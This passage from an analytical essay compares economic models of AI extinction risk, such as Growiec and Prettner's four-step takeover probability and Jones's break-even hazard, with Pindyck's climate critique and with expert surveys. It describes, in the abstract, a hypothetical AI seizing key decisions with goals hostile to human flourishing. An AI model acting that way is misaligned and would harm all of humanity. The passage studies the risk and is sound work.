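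The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well. Large spending on safety can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher than 1 percent, the spending is more effective or the calculation includes some concern for future generations.

### Scenarios of takeover and extinction

Jones leaves open how AI would cause extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the danger into four steps, each with its own probability:

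1. Transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people (p₁).
2. It takes over the most important decisions (p₂).
3. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃).
4. If its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change (p₄).

Humanity is lost if the AI takes over with bad goals, or if it takes over with good goals that later go wrong:

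p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is one half, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner choose sets of probabilities that reproduce the estimates of well-known experts, which range from below 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. They call these sets rough numerical guesses because they know of no survey that has asked experts about the four steps separately.

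An AI could harm people in several ways. It might pursue a goal unrelated to people, or one that includes most of what they need but omits something essential, such as fresh water. An AI with good intentions might cause slow environmental damage without recognizing the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economic work on extinction risk takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans.

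The estimates of acceptable risk do not use the guessed probabilities. Like Jones's second model, they compare welfare with and without AI and solve for the risk at which the two are equal. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75 percent a year if AI does not take over. In their baseline, growth rises to 30 percent after a takeover, η is 1.5 and ρ is 3 percent. They find that society should develop the AI only in these cases:

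- If extinction would come immediately or not at all, its probability must be below 0.28 percent.
- If extinction is certain but delayed, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If the immediate risk is 0.003 percent and the AI's goals might go wrong after 50 years, the probability of that later failure must be below 1.2 percent.
- If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never develop the AI.

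The first two limits express the same trade-off. At a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 percent of the value of the future, so losing that part is as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

A limit of 0.28 percent is far stricter than Jones's cutoffs, even though the assumed growth is three times as fast. The main reason is that the two papers value life today differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, and their published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5 percent of the maximum possible utility, so even explosive growth could add almost nothing. These assumptions also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper.

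Recalculating the same case with v at 6 shows how much this matters:

| η | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner | Their acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The two columns of acceptable risk are close when η is 1 but differ by a factor of thousands when η is 2. Growiec and Prettner are right that a higher η lowers the acceptable risk, but much of the extreme drop in their results comes from a value of life that rises with η to levels far above those implied by people's choices about safety. Jones avoids this by adjusting his utility function so that v starts at 6 for every η.

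They also estimate how much society should pay to make AI safe if it cannot be stopped. With η at 1, society should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The figure is this high partly because consumption in their scenario grows by 30 percent a year, so after eight years the remaining eighth would exceed everything people consume today. They conclude that spending on AI safety is far too low, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage.

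### Waiting and its costs

Most of these models offer a choice between adopting AI and rejecting it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examined a third option, adopting it slowly. As Jones summarizes their result, the best policy can be to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are irreversible. A society that can't undo a disaster has a reason to learn more before it takes the risk. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that the harms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model are uncertain and that those who cause them do not bear them in full. It also criticizes models of this kind for judging the future only by consumption, utility or survival, which leaves out much of what makes a life good.

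Delay is attractive only if waiting is reasonably safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that many models treat a society without growth as perfectly safe, although dangerous technologies may already exist. If the existing risk of disaster is 0.2 percent a year, the total risk over a century of stagnation is 18 percent. If faster progress removes the danger after 50 years, the risk over the century is 9.5 percent, so progress is the safer choice unless it adds a comparable risk of its own. Growth may also make people rich enough to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

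People also die of ordinary causes while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

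(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent under the same formula.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens it because the extra centuries of life count for less. Very slow safety progress favors an early launch because waiting achieves little, but never launching is best if the risk is extreme and safety hardly improves.

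In the reply *Full speed ahead*, Häggström notes that some of Bostrom's settings favor an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk of doom, and criticizes the exclusive focus on people alive today. This focus matters a great deal because anyone who gives weight to future generations has much more to lose from extinction, and the chance that people alive now might live longer does not reduce what future generations would lose. Bostrom presents the calculation as one perspective and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

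### Rules for slowing AI down

A regulator who wants to slow AI down without stopping it must decide how much danger and how much delay to allow. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. The regulator limits the monthly chance of catastrophe to about 1 percent. It also limits the delay to 12 months so that a rival cannot overtake the laboratory.

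The laboratory can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In Gan's example, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without further safety work, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The laboratory has 30 months, which is the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. It therefore cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

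The laboratory can meet both by working only on safety at first and then following its original development schedule. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for research that would have required half of them a year earlier. It can use the rest for more safety work. In Gan's example, such a policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

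The 75 percent comes from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from data. Spread over 18 months, it implies a hazard rate (Jones's δ) of about 92 percent a year, nearly a hundred times Jones's 1 percent. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately, without converting one into the other. Gan therefore avoids putting a value on extinction, but the model cannot determine whether a particular reduction in risk is worth the services lost.

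Nearly all of these models have a single decision maker who weighs everyone's interests. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead study competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but can make it more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments improve matters in some cases. Jones described the same problem to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would not stop its rivals, and that it may be safer than they are. He suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

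## Which parts of the critique apply to the AI models

Economists who weigh AI-driven growth against extinction use much the same welfare function as climate economists, so they may have inherited some of its problems. *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, a commentary from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes this argument about Acemoglu and Lensman's model of slow adoption. Their model uses a growth framework that the mathematician Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s and that economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon. According to the commentary, the framework stands on "shaky scientific ground", and AI economics could end up serving a predetermined policy agenda.

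The AI models share a framework with climate-economy models, but not necessarily all its faults. Pindyck criticizes particular inputs, some of which matter less in the AI models and some of which matter more.

### The discount rate

Pindyck's first charge does not apply to Jones's simple model, because the discount rate cancels out. If a planner cares half as much about the future, the possible loss and the gain both count half as much, so the decision stays the same.

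The discount rate matters again once the model includes economic growth without AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, which builds on Jones, assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off and that the extinction risk is spread over time. Extinction then destroys a future that would have been richer than the present even without AI. With 10 percent growth under AI, an extinction risk of 1 percent a year and η just above 1, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

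It also matters in Jones's second model, where society faces a single risk when it adopts AI. If AI makes consumption infinite but leaves the death rate unchanged, Jones finds that the highest acceptable risk is

1 / [1 + (η − 1)v] × r / [r + (η − 1)g₀]

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate, which combines time preference with births and deaths. With η at 2, v at 6 and g₀ at 2 percent, the cutoff is 10 percent if r is 5 percent, 7 percent if r is 2 percent, and 3 percent if r is 0.5 percent. It approaches zero as r does, because no finite gain justifies risking an endless future that counts in full.

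A pause raises the same issue, since it delays the benefits of AI in exchange for lower risk. The forum post models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent.

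The discount rate usually matters less in models of AI risk than in climate models. Jones's safety-spending model covers only ten years, and raising its discount rate from 1 to 5 percent lowers the present value of a life saved at the end of the decade by about a third. For a climate loss a century away, switching from Stern's discount rate to Nordhaus's divides the present value by 33.

### The curvature of utility

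In the AI models, the curvature of utility, η, replaces the discount rate as the most disputed choice. At a hazard of 1 percent, society should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction if η is 1 and about 4 percent if η is 2. Both values of η are within the range Pindyck considers reasonable.

The reason resembles the problem with damage functions. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, whatever the value of η. The versions therefore agree about the present and diverge as people grow richer:

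| Consumption compared with today | v if η = 1 | v if η = 2 | v if η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 percent higher | 6.1 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

Nobody has observed a society ten times as rich as the United States, just as nobody has observed a modern economy after 6°C of warming. The upper limit on utility is also uncertain, and the forum post cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products may raise it over time. For example, an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine.

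Economists have some evidence on η because they can compare people with different incomes today, but the evidence is contradictory. In Jones's model, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by about η + 1/v percent, or η + 0.17 percent at today's level. Martin and Pindyck (*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, 2020) cite estimates that a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a life by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent. These estimates would put η at roughly 0.4, but the finance and macroeconomics research that Martin and Pindyck also cite puts it between 2 and 5.

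Jones shows that for any η of 1 or less, including 0.4, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1. Rejecting an ethical assumption because of what it implies is reasonable, but it means that the modeler's judgment of the answer helps determine the input, so Pindyck's complaint about freedom in choosing parameters applies in full.

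### The value of the lives at stake

A model of extinction doesn't need a damage function, because the loss is total. This removes the part of climate-economy models that Pindyck criticizes most. The modeler still has to choose v, the value of the lost lives compared with extra consumption.

There is much more evidence for v than there was for damage functions in 2013. Economists have estimated it from the choices people make about risk, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. According to Martin and Pindyck, most estimates put the value of a life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7, which corresponds to a v of 3 to 10 before discounting. A study of soldiers who re-enlisted implied only $3 million to $4 million per life, while a study of married couples' job choices implied $9 million to $13 million. Jones's first paper uses consumption of about $40,000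 per person, but he later used $56,000, which would lower v from 6 to about 4.5.

These estimates come from small risks to individuals, and applying them to a risk to everyone at once is another extrapolation. Martin and Pindyck calculate that a life value of 7 times lifetime consumption makes the US population worth about $3,000 trillion. That is almost four times the present value of all US output over the next 40 years, so society could not pay that much to save everyone. They also cite a study that estimated the usual value of a life at $8.4 million and the amount people would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000. People might want to pay more to escape certain death than a small risk implies, but their wealth limits what they can pay.

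How much weight to give people not yet born is a harder problem. Giving them more weight raises the SCC in climate models, since they suffer most of the damage, but in AI models it can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on what AI does for them. Jones gives an example without discounting, in which the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles their lifespans, it also doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction.

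AI might also increase the number of people born. In the forum post, AI raises population growth by n a year while it runs, and Jones's stopping rule becomes

v(c*) = g / (δ − n)

Extra population growth (n) cancels an equal amount of extinction hazard. With 10 percent economic growth and a 1 percent hazard, society stops when v reaches 10 if n is zero, and when v reaches 20 if n is 0.5 percent. If n is 1 percent or more, society never stops.

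That conclusion assumes that two people matter exactly twice as much as one. A pseudonymous blogger, harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tested other assumptions. Jones's second model lets AI lower the death rate but not raise the birth rate, so harsimony replaced both with a single rate of population growth, which AI raises from 1 to 2 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk was:

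| How welfare depends on population | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original version | 30% |
| In proportion to the number of people | 52% |
| With the logarithm of the number of people | 36% |
| With a still more curved function | 8% |

At today's population, the most curved function gives almost no weight to additional people, so the 8 percent is close to the 7 percent that Jones found when infinite consumption was AI's only benefit. The logarithmic result is less reliable because harsimony's derivation sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero. Counting people in billions would change the result. A change of units usually wouldn't matter, but it does here because the model also sets the value of extinction to zero.

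Pindyck's criticism of damage functions applies only in part to the AI models, because the value they place on a present life has an empirical basis, though that basis is weakest for large risks. How much to value future people is a moral choice, and it can change the acceptable risk from 8 to 52 percent.

### The probability of extinction

Pindyck's most serious charge against climate-economy models is that they provide no information about catastrophes. The AI models do address catastrophe, since extinction is their subject. But Pindyck also criticizes where the probabilities come from, and that criticism applies more strongly to the AI models.

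Estimates of climate sensitivity are based on physics, and their likely range, 2.5 to 4°C, spans less than a factor of two. Estimates of the extinction hazard, δ, have no comparable basis. Jones made up his values of 1 and 2 percent a year, while the forecast that Gan uses implies about 92 percent. Growiec and Prettner's four-step formula identifies the events that would have to happen, as Roe and Baker's formula identifies the feedbacks, but the probabilities of all four steps are guesses.

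Jones's models also include only two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which AI brings great prosperity. They leave out disasters such as an engineered virus that kills a tenth of humanity or a collapse that permanently halves consumption. A modeler who included them would need to specify how likely each is and how much harm it does, which would bring back something like a damage function.

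### Random draws

Pindyck's objection to Monte Carlo simulation applies to Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, which reports averages over 10 million draws from ranges that Jones chose. It does not apply to *The A.I. Dilemma*, where Jones uses no random draws but calculates results for a few stated values and lets readers compare them.

With that many draws, the sampling error in the average budget of 8.1 percent of GDP is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The assumptions matter far more. Raising the upper limit on the initial risk more than doubled the average, and counting one future generation raises it to 18.4 percent. The simulation also draws each input separately, so a large danger is no harder or easier to reduce than a small one. If the most dangerous forms of AI are also the hardest to make safe, the average budget would be different.

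The draws also did not reveal the apparent error in units described earlier, because every run used the same formula. As Pindyck argued about climate models, simulation cannot make up for a mistaken account of how one variable affects another.

A simple inequality is more informative than the average because a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can see which input would have to change. According to Jones, spending nothing is best when ξT × WTP is below 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In his baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. Correcting the units removes T and lowers the product to 0.3, so spending nothing is best.

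### Explaining and recommending

Pindyck accepts using models to reason about how things interact, but not claims that models can supply the numbers. He compares economists with atmospheric scientists, who have learned a great deal about how weather develops but do not claim to know when the next hurricane will arrive.

*The A.I. Dilemma* largely meets this standard. Its main lessons are that very rich people gain little from more consumption but that longer lives can justify larger risks. These lessons are qualitative, so they do not require a correct value for δ, though they do depend on utility having an upper limit.

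*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) goes further and recommends a scale of spending. The published version still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios it considers. Jones told Gilson that even a 1 percent probability of disaster justifies action that is "economically large and meaningful." But once the units are corrected, a 1 percent risk is too small to justify any spending in his own baseline.

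Pindyck's complaint about black boxes has little force against the AI models. Jones's simple model fits on a page, and a reader can rework his tables with a calculator. Small models can still contain errors, but outsiders can find them. The code for the forum post's table of optimal pauses had settled on solutions that were not the best available, an error announced in August 2025 along with a corrected program. Transparency does not guarantee that people will use a model cautiously, though. Gilson's article introduces the spending estimate with "Jones has run the numbers", and readers may trust a result from 10 million simulations more than the guesses behind it justify.

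### The models Pindyck builds himself

Pindyck's own work on catastrophes shows what kind of model he accepts. He and Ian Martin of the London School of Economics wrote two papers that use assumed hazards, a simple utility function and, in the second, a value of life. Jones cites both as part of the literature his work builds on.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, asked which of several threats a society should eliminate when preventing each one, considered alone, would be worth its cost. They begin with two disasters that will each halve consumption at a future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption today and at that date. With η at 2 and no discounting, society would pay up to 40 percent to prevent one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Total welfare is:

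- **Prevent neither:** −5
- **Prevent one:** −4.62
- **Prevent both:** −4.73

Society does best by preventing only one disaster. Paying for the first project leaves it poorer, so paying for a second would hurt more. It also has less to gain from the second project, because preventing the first disaster has already made the future less bleak.

They then derive a general rule, that benefits add but costs multiply. Let w be the share of consumption society would pay to prevent a catastrophe, and τ the share it would actually cost. In terms of welfare, the benefit is B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and the cost is K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. Adding another project is worthwhile only if

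B / K > 1 + the sum of B for the projects already chosen

To illustrate the rule, Martin and Pindyck applied it to seven threats, with ρ and growth both at 2 percent. They converted deaths into equivalent losses of consumption:

| Threat | Expected events per year | Average loss | Cost of prevention | Society would pay (η = 2) | Society would pay (η = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
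| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Preventing any one of the seven threats is worth more than it costs, but society should not prevent them all. With η at 2, it should leave out climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher η strengthens the case for preventing the climate catastrophe because that catastrophe is assumed to be rare but severe. Storms are only just excluded when η is 4, with a benefit-cost ratio of 4.7 against a required 4.8, so a small change in an assumed hazard could reverse that result.

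Pindyck and his coauthor use inputs as uncertain as those he criticizes, but they present them differently. They call the estimates speculative and largely illustrative, describe ρ and η as policy parameters, and show that the ranking changes with η. Their main result, that society cannot judge large projects one at a time, does not depend on the numbers in the table.

This result also matters for AI because Jones calculates a safety budget without considering what society spends on other dangers. If η is 2 and society has already prevented the five chosen threats, the required ratio is about 1.45, so an AI safety program that costs 1 percent of consumption would have to be worth about 1.4 percent.

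AI extinction cannot simply be added to the table as an eighth row. In the 2015 model, a fall in consumption to zero is infinitely bad when η is above 1, so society would give up everything to prevent it, however unlikely it was. The 2020 paper instead measures the harm from deaths using the value of a life. If a life is worth 7 times lifetime consumption and η is 2, a death is as bad as an 88 percent fall in one person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5 percent of the population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. But the paper assumes that survivors carry on as before and that some of the benefit of a dead person's wealth passes to others, and neither would be true of extinction.

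Martin and Pindyck estimate that society would pay about 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the threat of pandemics that occur on average once every 50 years and have an average death rate of 4 percent. For the United States, this is roughly $1 trillion a year, compared with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2018 budget of about $8 billion. Even if a life is worth only two or three times lifetime consumption, society would still pay at least 4 percent of consumption. They conclude that society should spend far more on preventing pandemics.

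Pindyck will thus draw a policy conclusion from a small model when the direction is clear under a wide range of assumptions. Jones's conclusion about AI safety has the same form but less support. Martin and Pindyck could use the death tolls of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and they cite separate studies that found ways to reduce pandemic risk at a much lower cost. Jones had no record of AI catastrophes to use and had to assume how effective safety spending would be.

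### The break-even hazard

A model can also be useful without an estimate of δ if it shows how large δ would have to be to change the decision. In Jones's simple model, even the first year of AI isn't worth the risk if δ exceeds g/v. With g at 10 percent and v at 6, the break-even value of δ is 1.67 percent a year. Someone deciding whether to start only needs to judge whether δ is above or below that value. Neither ρ nor η affects the break-even value, although η still determines how long to continue.

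The break-even hazard shifts with the assumed growth rate and value of life:

| AI-driven growth | v = 3 | v = 6 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 percent | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 30 percent | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The break-even hazard is twenty times as high in the most favorable case for AI as in the least favorable. This range is wide, but much narrower than the range of opinions about how dangerous AI is.

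The table also assumes that the economy would not grow at all without AI, which favors AI. In the forum post's version, with ordinary growth of g₀ and risk spread over time, the break-even hazard works out to

(g − g₀) / {v + (g₀/ρ)[1 + (η − 1)v]}

With g at 10 percent, g₀ at 2 percent and v at 6, this gives:

| | ρ = 1% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1.00% | 1.14% | 1.25% |
| η = 2 | 0.40% | 0.62% | 0.91% |
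| η = 3 | 0.25% | 0.42% | 0.71% |

Every figure is below 1.67 percent, and ρ and η now both affect the decision to start. The original test is therefore simple partly because it leaves out ordinary growth. The tables also compare running AI now with never running it, so they cannot show whether waiting for safer AI would be better than either.

The test still settles the question for people with strong views. A 1 percent chance that AI causes extinction over ten years of use implies a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, which is below every figure in both tables, and a 75 percent chance implies about 14 percent a year, which is above all of them. But a chance of 5 to 10 percent implies a hazard of about 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which is low enough for society to start using AI in Jones's original model. With ordinary growth, ρ at 2 percent and η at 2, society should start if the chance is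 5 percent but not if it is 10 percent.

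## Whether expert judgment works better for AI risk

To apply the break-even test, a government needs at least a rough idea of the extinction hazard, δ, which it can't get from Jones's models or from past disasters. Pindyck proposed filling a similar gap in climate economics by asking experts about outcomes. Researchers have been asking experts about extinction from AI since 2016, so there is now some evidence on how well this approach works for AI risk.

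### What AI researchers answer

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Its *FAQ* lists four editions, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2016 edition, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction, a figure that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes.

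For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15 percent took part, or 2,778 people. To see how much the wording mattered, the team gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

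| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from an inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Respondents should therefore give it a probability no higher than the one they give for extinction from AI advances in general, but the median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. A twofold difference can determine whether using AI passes the break-even test.

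The wording also includes disempowerment, which people might survive. Jones's model counts only death, so these answers probably overstate the probability it needs.

Wording had larger effects on other questions. Researchers on average expected an even chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that it could do every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. Those who saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

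The answers also depend on who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics did the same, the averages are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event, asked a nearly identical question before it began, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers.

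It is unclear whose answers deserve more weight. Participants in the 2023 survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, whereas confident respondents in Pindyck's climate survey tended to give lower ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. This is a reason to give more weight to people who have studied the danger, but some of them may have studied it because they were already worried.

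In a newer survey about what researchers want to happen, more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). In 2023, about 35 percent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the results are only roughly comparable. Someone who wants to stop may believe the hazard is above its break-even value, but may also be worried about jobs or misuse.

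### Forecasters and experts who stayed apart

A survey mostly records first reactions, whereas a tournament gives people time and reasons to reconsider. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants went through four stages of discussion and forecasting, as Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

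Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In Pindyck's climate survey, climate scientists' average estimate of the social cost of carbon was less than twice that of economists. The two ratios measure different things, but they suggest that the groups disagree more about AI, even after months of debate.

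The tournament is now four years old, and FRI's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. FRI had to revise its launch report after readers found an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' judgments, according to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*.

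The newest results on catastrophe come from May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panelists' estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The panelists considered a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

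| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are upper limits for extinction, since an event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of the population. The two groups of forecasters gave similar estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. So the superforecasters' low numbers in 2022 don't necessarily mean that they thought AI was generally safe.

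### From a cumulative probability to a yearly hazard

Most of these figures give the chance of a disaster at some point before a certain date, whereas δ is a yearly rate. If the hazard is the same every year, Jones's survival formula converts a chance p of extinction within T years as follows:

δ = −ln(1 − p) / T

The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent covered about 78 years, from 2022 to 2100, which implies a hazard of −ln(0.9962)/78, or about 0.005 percent a year. The head of alignment science at Anthropic gave a much higher estimate in September 2026, writing that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10 percent (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). That implies a hazard of at least −ln(0.9)/10, or 1.05 percent a year.

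The table compares four estimates, including the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, with two of the break-even values. The break-even value is 1.67 percent in Jones's original model and 0.62 percent in the version with ordinary growth, ρ = 2 percent and η = 2.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly hazard | Below 1.67%? | Below 0.62%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 78 years | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
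| AI experts in the tournament, 3% | 78 years | 0.04% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, over 10% | 10 years | Over 1.05% | Unclear | No |
| AI Futures Project, 75% | 18 months | 92% | No | No |

Starting to use AI is justified under the lowest expert estimates but not under the highest one, so expert judgment does not settle the question for a government that takes all the estimates seriously.

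The conversion also assumes the risk is spread evenly. Over 78 years, the AI experts' 3 percent implies a low annual hazard, but the danger may be concentrated in the years when AI first surpasses people. If all of it fell within five years, the annual hazard in those years would be 0.61 percent, almost exactly the lower break-even value. FRI's newer forecasts help because they give several dates. Under rapid progress, they imply a hazard of about 0.2 percent a year up to 2050, which is lower than every break-even value calculated above, even though it covers disasters less severe than extinction.

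A more basic problem is that these surveys do not measure the risk from using AI for one more year, which Jones's model requires as an input. Respondents estimate the risk in the future they expect, which may include new regulations, a pause, or no advanced AI at all. Someone might give a low number because they expect governments to intervene. FRI's two scenarios distinguish slow from rapid progress, but they do not compare using AI with stopping.

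A year may also be the wrong unit for measuring the risk. Gan argues that part of the danger comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. This part depends on how far developers advance, so spreading the same advance over more years does not reduce it. A survey could instead ask about the total risk of developing AI that doubles people's income. In Jones's simple model, with v at 6, society should accept a risk of up to 10.4 percent for such a gain if η is 1, and 7.7 percent if η is 2, however long the doubling takes.

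### What would lower the risk

Pindyck also asked his respondents how far emissions growth would have to fall to prevent a very large loss of GDP. Without an answer to the equivalent question about AI, an estimate of extinction risk cannot show how much a safety measure is worth.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to asking this question. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The 272 participants judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, both if organizations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards and if they adopt "pragmatic mitigations."

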